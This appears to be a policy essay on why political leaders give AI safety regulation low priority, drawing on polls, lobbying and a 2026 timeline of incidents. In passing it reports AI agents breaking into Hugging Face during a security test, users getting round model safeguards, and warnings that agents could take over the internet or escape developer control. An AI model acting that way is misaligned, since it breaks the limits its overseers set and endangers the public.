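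AI safety rules have the features that voters failed to reward. If a testing requirement stops a company from releasing a model that would have helped criminals shut down a hospital, the patients never learn that they were in danger, but the company can tell everyone how many months it lost. A leader who expects this has good reason to do too little about risks that have not yet caused harm. The result on individual payments is even more discouraging. A regulator benefits everyone collectively, so a leader might get little credit for creating one even after an attack.

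The comparison has limits. A national AI law would cost taxpayers little and might get far more attention than a flood barrier in one county. Leaders also want things other than votes. Sunak, for example, hosted a summit that was unlikely to win him many. And a government can choose relief over prevention only if it can still provide relief after the disaster. People who fear losing control of AI doubt that it could.

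### Popular rules, low priority

Few other policies have as much support among Americans as AI regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late September that 86 per cent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development, and 73 per cent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Respondents worried even more about other people using AI to do harm.

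Support crosses party lines. In May the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, published a poll of Republican voters in which 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release, as Kahn reported. In the same poll, 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security. No American president has asked Congress for that power. The Quinnipiac result makes these figures hard to dismiss, although a campaign group may choose favourable wording.

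Far fewer people base their vote on AI. In a poll of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35 per cent counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The economy reached 85 per cent, the cost of living 84, health care 69 and the war with Iran 64. Respondents could name several issues, which raises the figures for lower-ranked ones. In May, before the worst incidents of the year, Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026) asked likely voters in competitive congressional districts which single issue Congress should put first, and about 1 per cent chose AI. Because both the timing and the question differed, the two polls can't show how much of the gap came from events and how much from the question.

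On election day, 3 November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left less than a third of voters for all other issues combined.

Politicians had expected this. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of these staff, 93 per cent named inflation and 6 per cent named AI or data centres. Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answers about AI. Their judgement matters even if it was wrong, because they advise members of Congress on where to spend their time.

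British opinion looks similar on the first point. In a survey of more than 3,500 UK residents, published in March 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent about two years earlier. But people who would be more comfortable with regulated AI can still vote on other issues, such as hospital waiting times. Starmer's government had postponed its AI bill weeks before the survey came out, and kept postponing it afterwards.

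*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few people thought Democrats or Republicans had an advantage on AI, and that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Many respondents were probably giving their opinion of Trump rather than of his AI policy, since 64 per cent disapproved of his overall performance in a separate poll that autumn.

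Voters favour AI rules but give them low priority, so a prime minister can promise them, or quietly drop the promise, without losing many votes. This is most likely to change if AI becomes part of an issue that already decides votes. Ortutay and Sanders found that about eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to protect workers, and about the same share said so of keeping AI under human control. Data centres have already become a local issue. In a Quinnipiac poll, 72 per cent of respondents opposed having one in their community, and in a Gallup poll 30 per cent of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote. A leader who responded to those worries would write rules on jobs and electricity bills, which would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

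### Companies, growth and rivals

Companies can offer leaders rewards that arrive before the next election. Like disaster relief, an investment promise comes with a figure and often with named places, and the leader can announce it in person. Macron announced €109 billion of investment before the Paris summit, and Starmer announced £31 billion during Trump's state visit. Some of that money may never arrive, and some would have come anyway, but the leader gets the headline immediately, when the consequences of leaving a safety law unwritten are not yet visible.

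AI companies and investors also put money into the 2026 American elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants light national rules in place of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored his state's law on frontier models and was running for Congress. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

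On those early figures, the opponents of stricter rules had much more money, but its effect on leaders is less clear. Campaign spending is most likely to influence legislators, who can see a supporter of regulation attacked and decide to avoid the subject. For presidents and prime ministers, access probably matters more than advertising. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, and calls from men who could reach him directly led him to cancel his May order.

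The fear of falling behind works differently, because a leader can hold it sincerely without losing political support. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The slogan reflects a real collective action problem. Even if the United States and China would both be safer developing AI more slowly, each might still prefer to race, either to get ahead if it expects the other to slow down or to keep up if it doesn't.

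This pressure to compete with China does not seem to come from voters. In Ortutay and Sanders's report, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with China, while eight in ten said the same about human control. The argument for competing reaches leaders mainly through advisers, security officials and companies, some of which would benefit from lighter rules.

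By September 2026, however, the industry was no longer united. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked developers to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny, and democratic governments to coordinate safety standards. He also asked both to accept that negotiations with China would be necessary. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

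David Sacks answered the next day that Amodei's proposal looked like regulatory capture, in which established companies get rules that hold back newer rivals. If Anthropic found its own models frightening, Sacks wrote, it could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that the company would face huge legal claims if its products enabled a damaging cyberattack. These are fair points about motive, but they do not answer Amodei's argument that one company acting alone would not be enough, a problem the two governments also face. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry, dismissed the risks as overblown.

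Businesses were no longer all pressing for the same thing, which left leaders more room for their own judgement. A leader could now justify acting by saying that the industry had asked for it, or justify not acting by quoting Sacks and Huang.

### What happened in 2026

If events drive policy, leaders with different beliefs should change their policies at about the same time. The table lists the year's main incidents and warnings alongside what leaders did next.

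| Date in 2026 | Incident or warning | Leaders' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, which can find serious security flaws | US officials warn banks and restrict access to the model |
| 21 May to 2 June | None comparable | Trump cancels an order on voluntary testing, then signs a similar one |
| June | Officials fear that users could get round the safeguards on two newer Anthropic models | The White House bans both for about two weeks |
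| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security test | Albanese's new AI framework deals mainly with other subjects; Burnham takes office with a domestic programme |
| 12–14 September | The heads of leading laboratories call for a slowdown | Trump calls the fears a "hoax"; China's foreign ministry calls the debate "fear-mongering" |
| 21–24 September | Leaders meet at the United Nations | Støre, Stubb and others ask for mandatory testing; Trump rejects global control; Xi tells him that both countries must keep AI under human control |
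| Late September to 4 October | More disclosures about agents, including the Medicare breach in Australia | Burnham promises to put AI at the centre of his G20 year; Trump announces a voluntary accord and a task force |
| 9–10 November | AI-assisted cyberattacks continue to rise | Macron launches the Paris Call; Albanese promises a regulator |
| Late November | British officials report the rise in attacks, and AISI's directors write to Burnham | Burnham warns of a "tipping point" and proposes four principles |

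According to Garekar, the White House used export control law in June to stop Anthropic from offering Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the United States had no safety law written for AI. The ban went further than the earlier limits on Mythos and came in the same month as Trump's order on voluntary review.

### Events and personalities

The strongest evidence that events matter more than personalities comes from September. The leaders who signed the joint appeal included Friedrich Merz, a German conservative, and Pedro Sánchez, a Spanish socialist. Within the same few weeks, Burnham said that insiders' warnings had made him think again, and Trump moved from talk of a "hoax" to an accord. It is very unlikely that so many politicians independently developed a personal interest in AI in one month.

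The pattern is somewhat weaker than it looks, because many of these leaders would have been making speeches anyway. World leaders speak at the United Nations every September, and Labour holds its conference soon afterwards. When Trump called the fears a hoax, the American midterms were less than seven weeks away and his approval rating was very low, so he may have been responding to voters as much as to the AI laboratories. But the schedule doesn't explain the choice of topic, since few leaders had used their speeches the year before to warn about losing control of AI.

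In 2025 leaders had moved together in the opposite direction. The governments of Macron, Merz and Albanese all backed looser or later AI rules, and Starmer's ministers postponed their bill. There was no public incident that year on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, Trump had returned to office, and governments were worried about growth. By the end of November 2026, Macron, Merz and Albanese had each endorsed demands for stronger control of frontier models. All three had stayed in office throughout, so a change of leader cannot explain the shift. Merz's two positions are compatible, because his complaint was about rules for industrial products, but his emphasis had changed.

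Incidents alone did not produce the shift. Mythos appeared in April and the break-in happened in July, yet most heads of government outside the United States said little about frontier AI until September. Støre began phoning colleagues after a warning from an Anthropic researcher, and the call for a slowdown came from company heads who could claim to know what was coming next. Leaders may need someone they trust to tell them what an incident means, or the incidents may have accumulated until they were impossible to ignore. Both explanations fit the dates, and both are probably partly true.

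The test is also complicated because when two leaders react differently, the reason may be their countries rather than the leaders themselves. On 14 September, Trump and the Chinese government dismissed the same warnings, though Trump is an elected president who comments on everything and the Chinese government spoke through a ministry spokesman. Their countries have the most advanced AI industries and each fears the other, which explains the shared response better than temperament does. Norway, Finland and Australia have no leading developer to protect, so their leaders could demand mandatory testing with little burden on companies at home.

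Personality explains more about how leaders acted once they had decided to act. Burnham and Albanese both lead centre-left parties in countries that depend on American models, yet Albanese responded to an incident with a planned regulator and Burnham with diplomacy. The incidents differed, but circumstances did not force Burnham to choose diplomacy, since he had a manifesto commitment to binding rules and a parliamentary committee urging him to act. According to Barker, Burnham's AI minister, Narayan, gave the public even more modest advice on 2 December, suggesting that people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" in case of further attacks.

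Each of Trump's steps towards more oversight in 2026 followed a new AI capability or incident, but he never proposed a general rule binding every frontier developer. He said the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He seems to have acted in response to events, but only as far as his own views, or those of the people he listened to, allowed.

The same incentives make it likely that many leaders will lose interest again. If attacks decline during 2027, voters will still worry about prices and hospitals, and a prime minister who has prevented an AI disaster will have no visible result to show them. A bill that a government introduces while people are alarmed may still be in committee when they have stopped worrying.
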